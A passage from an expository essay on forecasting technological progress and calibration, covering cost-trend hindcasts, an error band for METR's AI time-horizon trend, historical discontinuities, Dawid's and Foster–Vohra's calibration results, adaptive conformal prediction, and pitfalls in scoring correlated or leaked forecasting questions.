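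Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so this match is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. It is still some evidence, because a single value could have failed to fit all twenty horizons at once. But when they estimated θ directly from the individual cost records, the average was only about 0.25, and the test rejected that value. The higher value may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift. They think a single θ for all technologies is probably wrong.

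The surrogate data also don't account for shocks that affect several technologies at once, because the simulation treats each one separately. Chemicals often share raw materials and energy costs. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised many of those costs together, so the hindcasts for these products don't test how well the method handles that shock.

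In the hindcasts, errors shrank as the fitting window grew from 4 to 16 years, roughly as expected if each technology's drift were constant. This gives some reason to prefer the longer METR trend, from 2019, over the one from 2024. The evidence is limited because fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for windows longer than 16 years. A good causal reason to expect a lasting change in the speed of progress could also outweigh it.

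### How other technologies justify a forecast for one

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, using 33 yearly changes up to 2013. The drift was −0.10, so prices fell by about 10% a year, and the volatility was 0.15. Their formula gives a median price of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.18 and a 5% chance of a higher price than in 2013.

The same calculation gives the chance that solar will be cheaper than a rival technology in any given year. For example, if the rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and its price stays flat on average, the chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50% after about eleven years.

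Solar panels will have only one price in 2030, so the 5% needs support from other cases. Apart from θ, every number in the forecast comes from solar's own record. The other technologies show how often forecast errors of a given size occurred, after the errors are rescaled. In effect, the reference class is the set of forecasts made by this method, including the one for 2030. The method assumes that all the technologies follow the same kind of random process, but their speed (μ) and volatility (K) can differ, for example between solar panels and acrylic fibre. This is a much weaker requirement than Reichenbach's narrowest class, and the hindcasts can partly test it.

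The main weakness is the selection of technologies. Researchers chose the records chiefly because the data were available, and people are more likely to collect and publish data on products that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 technologies without significant improvement, including nuclear power and crude oil. They judged improvement from each complete record, including the years they later treated as unknown in the hindcasts. A forecaster who sees a technology's cost falling can't tell whether its complete record will pass the same test. Her errors could therefore be larger than those in the hindcasts, although removing half of the remaining technologies at random hardly changed how errors grew with time.

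The data measure unit cost, which is only a rough guide to improvement. Television sets became much better as they became cheaper, while safety requirements added to the cost of nuclear power. Someone who applies these results to an AI capability has to assume that capabilities follow the same process as costs, which the hindcasts did not test.

### Wright's law and expert forecasts

A better explanation of why costs fall might reduce forecast errors. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production in the 1930s, found that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind.

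*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the hindcasts with Wright's law for 51 technologies. The hindcasts assumed that future production was already known, an advantage no real forecaster has. Even so, Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's law, and the two usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

Cumulative production usually grows at a steady percentage rate because adding up many years smooths out the fluctuations. If it doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. For solar panels, log cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year, and log cost changed by −0.38 for each unit increase in log cumulative production. The product of these is −0.121, which matches the yearly drift in log cost estimated from the cost record alone.

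The laws give different forecasts if production growth changes. Under Wright's law, a government that subsidises solar panels would expect lower prices, provided that production causes the fall in cost. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation doesn't establish this. AI forecasters have the same difficulty with training compute, which has also grown roughly exponentially. While that continues, a trend over time and a trend against compute will give similar forecasts, and forecasters can't tell from past data which would hold if spending slowed.

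Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested forecasts by experts and by models for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The model forecasts used Moore's and Wright's laws and started from several past years. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it. The experts' ranges tended to be too narrow. Similarly, *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that expert technology forecasts are often seriously overconfident.

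But both methods underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the team cautions that it studied one period and a group of correlated technologies. These underestimates may therefore amount to little more than one independent error. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast. Neither result gives a forecaster a good reason to shift her median for AI, but the energy results are a reason to widen her range if many of her questions depend on the same industry.

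Experts may be more useful when asked about something other than cost. For *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts in 2024 to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed. They then projected costs from the records of technologies with similar ratings. For wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs in 83% to 100% of cases, although wide ranges can overlap easily. The approach suits new technologies, which have no cost history to extrapolate.

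### An error band for METR's time horizon

METR's longest trend has a doubling time of 196.5 days, or 1.86 doublings a year. Multiplying 1.86 by the natural logarithm of 2 gives a drift of about 1.29 a year. The forecaster also needs an estimate of volatility, and with so few years of data she may want to estimate it from other technologies.

Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies were also more volatile. For METR's trend, which has a drift of 1.29, a straight line through their estimates gives K = 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.29, or about 1.0. The trend covers about six years, so m is 6. For a forecast two years ahead, A is 2 + 4/6, or 2.67, and its square root is 1.63. One unit on the error scale is K√A, or about 1.63 in natural logarithms. That is a factor of about 5 in the time horizon, or about 1.3 years of progress when divided by the drift.

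Those figures leave out autocorrelation, which the hindcasts showed was necessary. With θ at 0.63, the factor rises to 7. But Farmer and Lafond also fitted a straight line to the same volatilities on logarithmic axes, which gives a K of only 0.61.

| Source of the volatility | One unit, independent shocks | One unit, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line fit (K = 1.0) | factor of 5.1, or 1.3 years | factor of 7.0, or 1.5 years |
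| Logarithmic fit (K = 0.61) | factor of 2.7, or 0.8 years | factor of 3.3, or 0.9 years |

Both fits give a volatility just under 0.10 at solar's drift of 0.10, but they differ at METR's drift because it lies outside the range of the data. Only five of the 53 technologies have a drift above 0.12, so both fits depend at the fast end on transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. DNA sequencing is the fastest, with a drift of 0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. That volatility is higher than either fit predicts, which is a reason to prefer the larger estimate, though one technology is weak evidence.

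Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The central forecast for two years after its release is about 13 times that, or 70 hours. With the larger volatility and θ = 0.63, one unit either way gives a range from 10 to 490 hours, which should contain the outcome about two times in three if the method applies.

The lower end of that range is already below METR's central estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months after Opus 4.5. Unlike costs, which can rise again, the longest horizon any system has reached can't fall unless METR revises its measurements, so the method gives too much probability to low values. But the formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the starting value exactly, and METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 suggests that measurement error alone could be as large as the shocks the formula allows for.

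The central forecast for when systems reach 167 hours is July 2028, and the one-unit band runs from about May 2027 to early 2032. The band extends further on the late side because errors have more time to accumulate if progress is slow. It is nearly five years wide, whereas changing METR's fitting window moved the central date by a year and a half. A forecaster who believes the three windows cover the plausible dates assumes that AI progress is much more predictable than older technologies suggest for progress this fast.

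### How often trends jump

The band allows for shocks of ordinary size, but some technologies have jumped much further. Explosives became about four times as powerful by weight over a thousand years, and then in 1945 the first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful by weight as any earlier explosive.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a sudden jump in a technology's progress by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a metric was at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention brings it to 800 now, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers call a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if they judge that it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

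A study of 38 trends found discontinuities of at least ten years' progress in 20 of them. Of the 88 discontinuities, 39 were large, and 14 of those were also robust. Ten events caused those 14, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large robust discontinuity.

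That 32% is too high as a base rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities (AI Impacts, 2019), and they describe the result as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, counts 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies. Its author assumes that a third of these would meet the stricter standard, which would give 8%.

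Applying either figure to AI requires choosing a unit, as Laplace's rule did. The average trend studied by AI Impacts had 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, which implies a 0.2% chance over two years. But 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities, so if METR adds ten data points in two years, the chance is 13%. The yearly rate includes long stretches of history when little happened, while the rate per data point depends on how often people recorded values.

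The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. The Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that it was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing along a superexponential curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships did not keep following it, and apparently nobody built one larger than the Great Eastern for forty years. A superexponential curve fitted to AI progress could fail in the same way, although ships face physical limits that software may not.

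A forecaster could have anticipated some of the jumps. Early aeroplanes were not much faster than ocean liners and could fly only short distances. Their growing speed did not affect the Atlantic record until 1919, when their range reached the width of the ocean and the record speed rose about fourfold at once. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could likewise have predicted the jump caused by intercontinental missiles. Someone forecasting AI progress can look for similar thresholds, such as a level of reliability below which companies won't let a system work unsupervised.

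The frequency of large discontinuities also varied with the kind of indicator. Of the 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 11 had a large discontinuity, compared with none of the six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for. The two AI trends in the study, computer chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in image recognition up to 2012, had no discontinuity of ten years or more.

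On a trend as fast as METR's, however, ten years of progress is an extremely high threshold. It corresponds to almost 19 doublings, which would take the time horizon from 320 minutes to about a thousand working years in a single step. A sudden sevenfold increase would surprise most forecasters and bring many of their predicted dates forward by a year and a half, but AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity.

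## Which frequency guarantees survive without independent trials

The error band for METR's time horizon should contain the outcome about two times in three, but the horizon will have only one value on any given date. That frequency can only hold across a series of forecasts, and the others in the series will concern different events, many of which share causes. The law of large numbers, the best-known link between probabilities and frequencies, usually assumes independent trials. Several later theorems don't require independence, but most of them require sequential feedback, which means the forecaster must learn each outcome before making the next forecast.

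### Dawid's theorem

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day and sees whether it rains before forecasting again. Dawid assumes that she is coherent, which here means that she starts with probabilities for every possible sequence of events and updates them by the laws of probability as she learns more. He does not assume that the days are independent or exchangeable, or even that the events are of the same kind.

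Someone then picks a set of days on which to test her, such as the days on which she said about 30%. The rule for picking a day can use anything she knew when she made that day's forecast, but not the outcome. (Otherwise a critic could pick only the dry days and find a frequency of zero.) Dawid proved that if the set grows without limit, she must be certain that the gap between the frequency of rain on those days and her average probability for them will shrink to zero. She must therefore be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

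The proof uses her errors, $e_i = Y_i - p_i$, where $Y_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ is her probability for it. According to her own probabilities, the error is $1-p_i$ with probability $p_i$ and $-p_i$ with probability $1-p_i$, so its expected value is zero whatever happened before.

This also works with dependent events, such as draws from the urn in the first section, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the forecaster raises her probability of red from 1/2 to 2/3. Her next error is then +1/3 with probability 2/3 and −2/3 with probability 1/3, so her expected error is zero. Her second forecast already takes the first draw into account, so her errors don't tend to add up in one direction.

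When she makes a forecast, she already knows all her earlier errors. The expected product of any two errors is therefore zero, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Each variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$ on average, which is at most 1/4, so

$$E\left[\left(\frac{e_1+e_2+\cdots+e_n}{n}\right)^2\right] \le \frac{1}{4n}$$

After 100 forecasts, the typical gap between a forecaster's average probability and how often the events happened is at most 5 percentage points, and after 2,500 it is at most 1 point, the same limits as for independent coin tosses.

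This makes a large gap unlikely after any given number of forecasts, but Dawid proves the stronger result that the gap eventually stays small. He divides the first error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, then adds them up. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the variance of this sum never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41. By the martingale convergence theorem, the sum then settles at a finite value with probability one, which is possible only if the plain average of the errors shrinks to zero.

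The theorem covers ranges as well as single events. If a forecaster gives a 75% range for an indicator every month, she must be certain that 75% of the ranges will contain the actual value in the long run.

It also provides a way to test assumptions such as those behind Laplace's rule. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, mostly in wet spells, and a forecaster uses the rule every day. Her forecasts settle at 30%, so she looks calibrated overall. But if it rains on 60% of the days that follow a wet day, her forecasts for those days are far too low. She could have identified each of those days in advance, so her assumptions made her certain that she would be calibrated on them too. The failure therefore counts against her assumption that the order of the days doesn't matter.

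### Being certain of calibration without being calibrated

Dawid's theorem describes what a coherent forecaster believes about her own calibration. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane points out that a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. She is certain she will be calibrated, but a few days of weather will probably prove her wrong.

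Dawid found the theorem troubling because a coherent forecaster cannot adjust her forecasts to correct for a poor record. Suppose she has given her median for an indicator in each of 100 months, and the actual value was higher in 80 of them. By her own probabilities, each value had an independent 50% chance of exceeding her median, so the chance of this happening in 80 or more months was less than one in a billion. But each forecast already took all the earlier months into account, so coherence requires her to keep giving a 50% chance that next month's value will exceed her median.

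Dawid thought she should raise them anyway. Forecasters are rarely calibrated in practice, and he could not accept a theory of rational belief that gave zero probability to something so common. He suggested that a person should treat her own probabilities as tentatively as she would treat a statistical model, and replace them when they conflict with the evidence. He admitted he had no guarantee that this would improve forecasts.

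Kadane was less troubled. He read the theorem as saying that the forecaster expects to have learned, by the infinitely distant future, everything that can be learned about the next day's rain, which he did not find unreasonable. No finite record strictly contradicts a claim about an infinite one. He objected more to the assumption that anyone has such a complete set of probabilities. The forecaster would have to list every future observation and discovery that could affect her forecasts, and decide in advance how she would respond to each.

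Without that commitment, the theorem does not apply. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) proves that if a forecaster only has to avoid guaranteed losses as she goes along, her successive forecasts need not be connected. AI forecasters are in roughly this position because they often change the model itself, as the AI Futures Project did when it cut the time horizon it thought an automated coder would need.

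### Questions that stay open together

Feedback matters even more than the commitment. Suppose ten events could happen by 2030, and all of them depend on whether AI systems become reliable enough to work unsupervised. If they do, all ten happen, and otherwise none do. A forecaster gives each event a 60% chance, which is exactly right.

| Ten forecasts of 60% | All ten happen | Exactly six happen | None happen |
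|---|---|---|---|
| Independent events | 0.6% | 25% | 0.01% |
| One shared cause | 60% | 0% | 40% |

A critic who assumes the ten events are independent will judge the forecaster much too cautious if all of them happen and far too confident if none do. Asking a thousand such questions instead of ten would not change that.

Dawid's proof does not apply here because the forecaster makes her tenth forecast without knowing her first nine errors. The errors are all +0.4 or all −0.6, so the expected product of any two is 0.24 instead of zero. If she learned each outcome before making the next forecast, she would say 60% once, then 100% or 0% for the other nine, and only the first forecast would have any error.

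A shared cause can pull the observed frequency away from the correct probability even if it only partly determines each event. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and each event has a 90% chance under fast progress and a 30% chance under slow progress. The right probability for each event is 60%, but the frequency over many such events will be close to either 90% or 30%.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent forecaster who gets feedback always expects to be calibrated. Without feedback, she expects to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events only if she regards them as independent. De Finetti's result implies that she expects their frequency to settle at some value. If she gave each event a 60% probability, she can be sure the frequency will settle at 60% only if she believes no shared cause could move it.

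Estimates of unrelated quantities can still be dependent if the same person makes them. Dawid discusses an argument by J. M. Harrison about people who estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. If 80% of the true values exceed someone's medians, she probably tends to guess too low. Harrison concluded that a person who isn't sure of her own calibration should never treat two of her estimates as independent. Likewise, a forecaster who misjudges the speed of AI progress is likely to be wrong in the same direction about electricity use, mathematics and jobs.

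The experts on the LEAP panel forecast many quantities for 2030 at the same time, so they could not use the outcome of one question to improve their answer to the next. A forecaster could get some feedback by answering each five-year question only after the previous one has closed, but she would see just five outcomes in 25 years. If she instead forecast an indicator one month ahead, she would see twelve outcomes a year, though doing this well wouldn't establish that she can forecast ten years ahead.

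She can also check how she revises her forecast while a question is still open. Dawid's argument applies to any bounded quantity, including her probability next month. A coherent forecaster expects that probability to equal, on average, her probability today. If her increases tend to be followed by more increases, she is reacting too slowly to news. She can run this test without waiting until 2030, but it only checks whether her forecasts are consistent over time, so a forecaster who never revises her forecast also passes.

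### No fixed method works on every sequence

Dawid asked in 1982 whether a coherent forecaster could learn enough from her own calibration record to become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. He thought it doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that it is impossible. For any forecaster, he describes a world in which the chance of rain depends on her forecast and always differs from it. For example, when she says 30%, the chance of rain is 80%, and when she says 70%, it is 30%. In the long run, it rains on 80% of the days for which she said 30%.

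In *The impossibility of inductive inference*, his reply to Oakes, Dawid gave an even simpler example. As Gupta and Ramdas present it, it rains whenever the forecaster gives a probability of 50% or less, and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. The rule is simple enough that a computer could predict the sequence perfectly, but the forecaster's own method can't, because the outcome depends on her forecast. In his later paper *On Individual Risk*, Dawid accepts that no method can guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of outcomes.

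Mark Schervish, another statistician in the 1985 discussion, observed that it is harder to construct a sequence of outcomes that makes many forecasters badly calibrated at once, because a sequence chosen to defeat one will usually give others a chance to do well. These examples rule out only a guarantee that holds for every fixed method and every possible sequence. They don't mean that someone forecasting AI progress will be badly calibrated, since that progress rarely depends on her predictions.

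### Calibration without knowledge

To build the sequences in these examples, an opponent must know each forecast before choosing the outcome. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) let the forecaster choose her forecasts partly at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide between saying 30% and 40%. The opponent, whom they call Nature, may know her method but not how the coin will land. They proved that the forecaster can then bring her stated probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as she likes, on any sequence.

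*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game. Nature chooses the weather for a fixed number of days, the forecaster chooses a method, and she loses more the worse her calibration. If Nature has to reveal its strategy, which may include random choices, the forecaster can calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest 10%. She will then be well calibrated if the game is long enough. John von Neumann proved that it makes no difference in such a game who reveals a strategy first, as long as both players can randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a randomised method that does just as well against every strategy, even if Nature reveals nothing. For forecasts in steps of 10%, the proof needs far more than a thousand days.

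The proof doesn't describe a method, but Dean Foster published a simple one in 1999, which Gupta and Ramdas adapt. The forecaster can say only 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and she keeps a record for each value. If it has rained on about 25% of the days when she said 25%, she says 25% again. If none of the values roughly matches its record, two neighbouring values must be wrong in opposite directions. For example, it may have rained on 50% of the days when she said 35% and on only 30% of the days when she said 45%.

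She then chooses between 35% and 45% with a weighted coin. Rain improves her record if she said 45%, because it has rained on less than 45% of the days when she gave that forecast, and a dry day improves it if she said 35%. She doesn't know which will happen, but the weather can't depend on how the coin lands, and with the right weights neither outcome makes her record much worse on average.

In Gupta and Ramdas's version, the forecaster doesn't need to randomise. She announces a range, such as 35% to 45%, and the end closer to the outcome counts as her forecast. After 1,000 forecasts, her calibration error exceeds a tolerance of 5 percentage points by at most 1 point. If she randomises between single numbers instead, the worst-case error above the tolerance shrinks much more slowly, and she needs about four times as many forecasts to halve it.

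This forecaster learns nothing about the weather except whether it rained. Foster and Vohra conclude that calibration alone can't distinguish someone with no knowledge of meteorology from someone who knows the true probabilities. They also describe a more general result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test ends after a finite number of forecasts and a forecaster who states the true probabilities is very likely to pass it, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it with the same high probability, whatever the outcomes are.

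A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands her subject. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that the method's random noise makes individual forecasts less accurate. The method also relies on feedback, so nobody could use it on a set of AI questions that all stay open until 2030. However, an ignorant forecaster can often be well calibrated on such a set just by giving every question the base rate of similar past questions.

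### Stronger tests and sharpness

One response is to test the forecaster on more sets of days. Foster and Vohra give the example of a place where two dry days alternate with two wet days. Someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, and also on the odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately. But she isn't calibrated on the days that follow two dry days, because it always rains then.

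In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid requires the forecaster to be calibrated on every set of days that a computer program could select using the information available beforehand. This criterion is often called computable calibration. Its main consequence, which Dawid derived in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), is that any two forecasters who use the same information and both meet the criterion must eventually agree.

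Suppose Ada's probability exceeds Ben's by more than 10 percentage points on infinitely many days. A program that can calculate both forecasts can pick out those days in advance. Ada's average forecast on those days would be more than 10 points above Ben's, which is impossible because both averages must match the same frequency. Dawid regards the probabilities on which such forecasters agree as objectively correct for that sequence of events, even though the sequence contains no repeated trials.

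This is the closest anyone has come to deriving a probability for a single event from frequencies without choosing a reference class, but it doesn't give a technology forecaster a number. Forecasters who meet the criterion are guaranteed to agree only in the limit, and *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) notes that they can differ substantially on any finite set of events. Changing the forecast for one event, such as the first AI proof of a prize problem, would not affect whether a forecaster meets the criterion. No method can guarantee meeting it, for the reason Oakes gave. *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) instead defines calibration on a finite set of predictions.

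The correct probabilities also depend on the information used. Two forecasters could both meet the criterion and still disagree if one knows only that AGI hasn't arrived since 1956 and the other also knows what current systems can do. Where the first says 4%, the second might say 1% in some cases and 20% in others, as long as her probabilities average 4% over those cases. Davidson's prior may therefore be a good forecast for the first forecaster but a poor one for the second. Dawid suggests that ignoring some information can still make sense, because forecasts that use fewer facts are easier to get right and to check.

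Roth and colleagues have a version of the agreement result for finite data. If two models disagree substantially about many people, the people on whom they disagree in the same direction form a large reference class. The outcome's frequency in that class must differ from the prediction of at least one model, and correcting that model makes it more accurate. Repeating this soon brings the models into agreement on nearly everyone. The disagreement thus identifies a useful reference class. But the method needs a sizeable sample from the same population, and two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive have no such sample.

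Randomisation also weakens the stronger criterion, computable calibration. Foster and Vohra report that a randomised method can pass every check a computer could run, on any sequence of outcomes. A forecaster using this method knows nothing at the start and eventually learns from the outcomes, so even perfect computable calibration would not prove that her early forecasts had any basis.

Sharpness provides a more practical answer. In another of Foster and Vohra's examples, dry and wet days alternate, and a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain before every dry day and a 90% chance before every wet one. She isn't perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are more useful for planning than those of someone who always says 50%, and her Brier score is 0.01 compared with 0.25.

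Sandroni's theorem doesn't rule out a test that fails everyone with a Brier score above 0.2, because it covers only tests that someone who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass. This test would fail someone who correctly gives 50% to every toss of a fair coin. A bad score may therefore only mean that the events were unpredictable, so it is better to compare forecasters on the same questions, including one who simply states the base rate. A forecaster who beats the base rate on many questions probably knows something about the subject.

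### Adaptive conformal prediction

Engineers face a related problem when they forecast a quantity whose behaviour keeps changing, such as electricity demand or a share price. A common method, conformal prediction, puts a range around any forecast based on past errors. A 90% range is made wide enough to have covered about 90% of those errors. This works if past and future errors are exchangeable, but the ranges become too narrow if the quantity starts to change faster.

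Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a correction in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The forecaster widens her range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. If α is the share of misses she is willing to accept and $\alpha_t$ is the share she aims for in period t, then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the value fell outside her range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ determines how fast she adjusts. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005.

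Suppose she forecasts an AI indicator every quarter, and progress speeds up in the second quarter.

| Quarter | $\alpha_t$ | Range she states | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | inside |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | outside |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | outside |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | inside |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98% | outside |
| 6 | −0.025 | every possible value | inside |

When $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the method gives a range that includes every possible value, so the outcome always falls inside it. In this example, $\alpha_t$ stays below zero for five quarters.

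The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by exactly $(\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1})/(\gamma T)$. Since $\alpha_t$ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, this difference shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds for any sequence of values, even if they are dependent, change their behaviour or are affected by her forecasts. Dawid worried in 1982 that a forecaster who corrects herself incoherently has no guarantee of doing better. Foster and Vohra's method and this one both provide such a guarantee, but only for the long-run frequency.

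With these settings, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within 19/T of 10%, where T is the number of forecasts. After 1,000 forecasts the margin is 1.9 percentage points, which an electricity company that forecasts daily reaches in under three years. After 20 quarterly forecasts the margin is 95 points, so for the first five years the guarantee allows any share of misses. Narrowing the margin to 9.5 points would take 50 years of quarterly forecasts.

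Even a very long record would not make the next range reliable. The guarantee applies to average coverage, and the method achieves it by compensating for past misses with later ranges that are too wide. In the third quarter, the forecaster calls her range a 94% range, but progress has just sped up, and the true chance that it contains the value might be 20%. Someone could also achieve exactly 90% coverage by giving a range that includes every possible value nine times in ten and an impossible range the tenth time, even though she would know in advance that the tenth range was wrong.

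Here is how far technology forecasting meets the conditions of each guarantee.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | Does technology forecasting meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A coherent forecaster is certain of long-run calibration (Dawid, 1982) | She has probabilities for every possible future from the start and learns each outcome before the next forecast | Partly, for monthly or quarterly forecasts of an indicator. Not for questions that stay open together for years |
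| She expects calibration without feedback (Kadane and Lichtenstein) | For exchangeable events, she regards them as independent | Rarely, because many AI questions depend on the overall speed of progress |
| A randomised method is calibrated on any sequence (Foster and Vohra) | Feedback after every forecast, random choices that nobody can predict, and a very long series | Only for frequent forecasts of an indicator, and it requires no knowledge of the technology |
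| Forecasters who pass every computable check eventually agree (Dawid, 1985) | The same information and an endless sequence of events | No. Any finite record leaves the probability of a particular event open |
| Ranges reach their stated coverage despite drift (Gibbs and Candès) | Feedback and hundreds of forecasts or more | Yes for daily data, hardly for quarterly data, and not for the first arrival of a technology |

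## Testing calibration when questions are few and correlated

Suppose a forecaster gave a 70% chance to each of 50 AI developments, and 27 of them (54%) happened. If the outcomes were independent, this gap of 16 percentage points would be about two and a half standard errors, and most people would call her overconfident. But AI questions often share causes and are open at the same time, so results such as Dawid's theorem don't apply. An evaluator first fixes the set of questions, then groups those that share a cause, chooses a test that allows for the groups, and reports how uncertain the result is.

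### Fixing the set of questions

The evaluator should decide which questions count before he looks at the forecasts, because several common ways of choosing them distort the result.

A question about whether something will happen by 2035 can resolve "yes" at any time, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening within ten years, and the 40 that happen are spread evenly over the decade. After five years, 20 questions have resolved, all of them "yes". If an evaluator scores only those 20, her forecasts look far too low. The evaluator can spot this problem by checking whether nearly all the questions that resolved before their deadlines resolved "yes".

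Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found questions that could be answered without forecasting in datasets used to test AI forecasters. One question, from a dataset of resolved questions, was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Anyone who knew in 2024 that the question had already resolved could deduce that the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for similar reasons. Evaluators can avoid this by including a question only if they could have confirmed either answer by now, which usually means waiting for the deadline.

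Repeated forecasts cause a different error. If someone says 70% every week for a year and the event doesn't happen, counting each forecast separately gives 52 misses from a single outcome. This makes the error bars much too narrow and gives the most weight to the questions that stayed open longest. The evaluator should use one forecast per question, made at a fixed time such as a year before the deadline. The choice of time matters because forecasting usually gets easier as the deadline approaches. Metaculus offers several settings for when to evaluate its forecasts. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* first suspected the site of choosing a flattering setting, but then guessed that the settings served different purposes.

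People also tend to write questions about events that could go either way. A forecaster's record on such questions has few forecasts near 0% or 100%, so it provides little evidence of how she handles unlikely events. Her Brier score will look poor too, because even calibrated forecasts of 50% have an expected score of 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for calibrated forecasts of 5%.

Software that writes questions from news articles tends to produce questions whose answer is "yes", because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question suggests the answer. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions without giving it any news, and it chose the right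 answer from four options up to 80% of the time.

Tests of language models on past events can also leak the answers. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. A model may also have seen what human forecasters said about the same questions. These flaws make high scores on past events hard to trust, though Paleka and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the flaws inflated any published result.

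### How many independent questions the record is worth

Once he has fixed the questions, the evaluator needs the effective sample size. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the observed frequency is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for n independent questions. The effective sample size is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 50 questions and ρ = 0.3, the effective number of independent questions is 50/15.7, or about 3.2. The standard error around a 70% forecast is √(0.7 × 0.3/3.2), or about 0.26, compared with 0.065 for 50 independent questions. The hypothetical forecaster's 16-point gap is about 0.6 standard errors, which is no evidence of overconfidence.

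More questions of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, a thousand questions provide only as much information as 3.3 independent ones.

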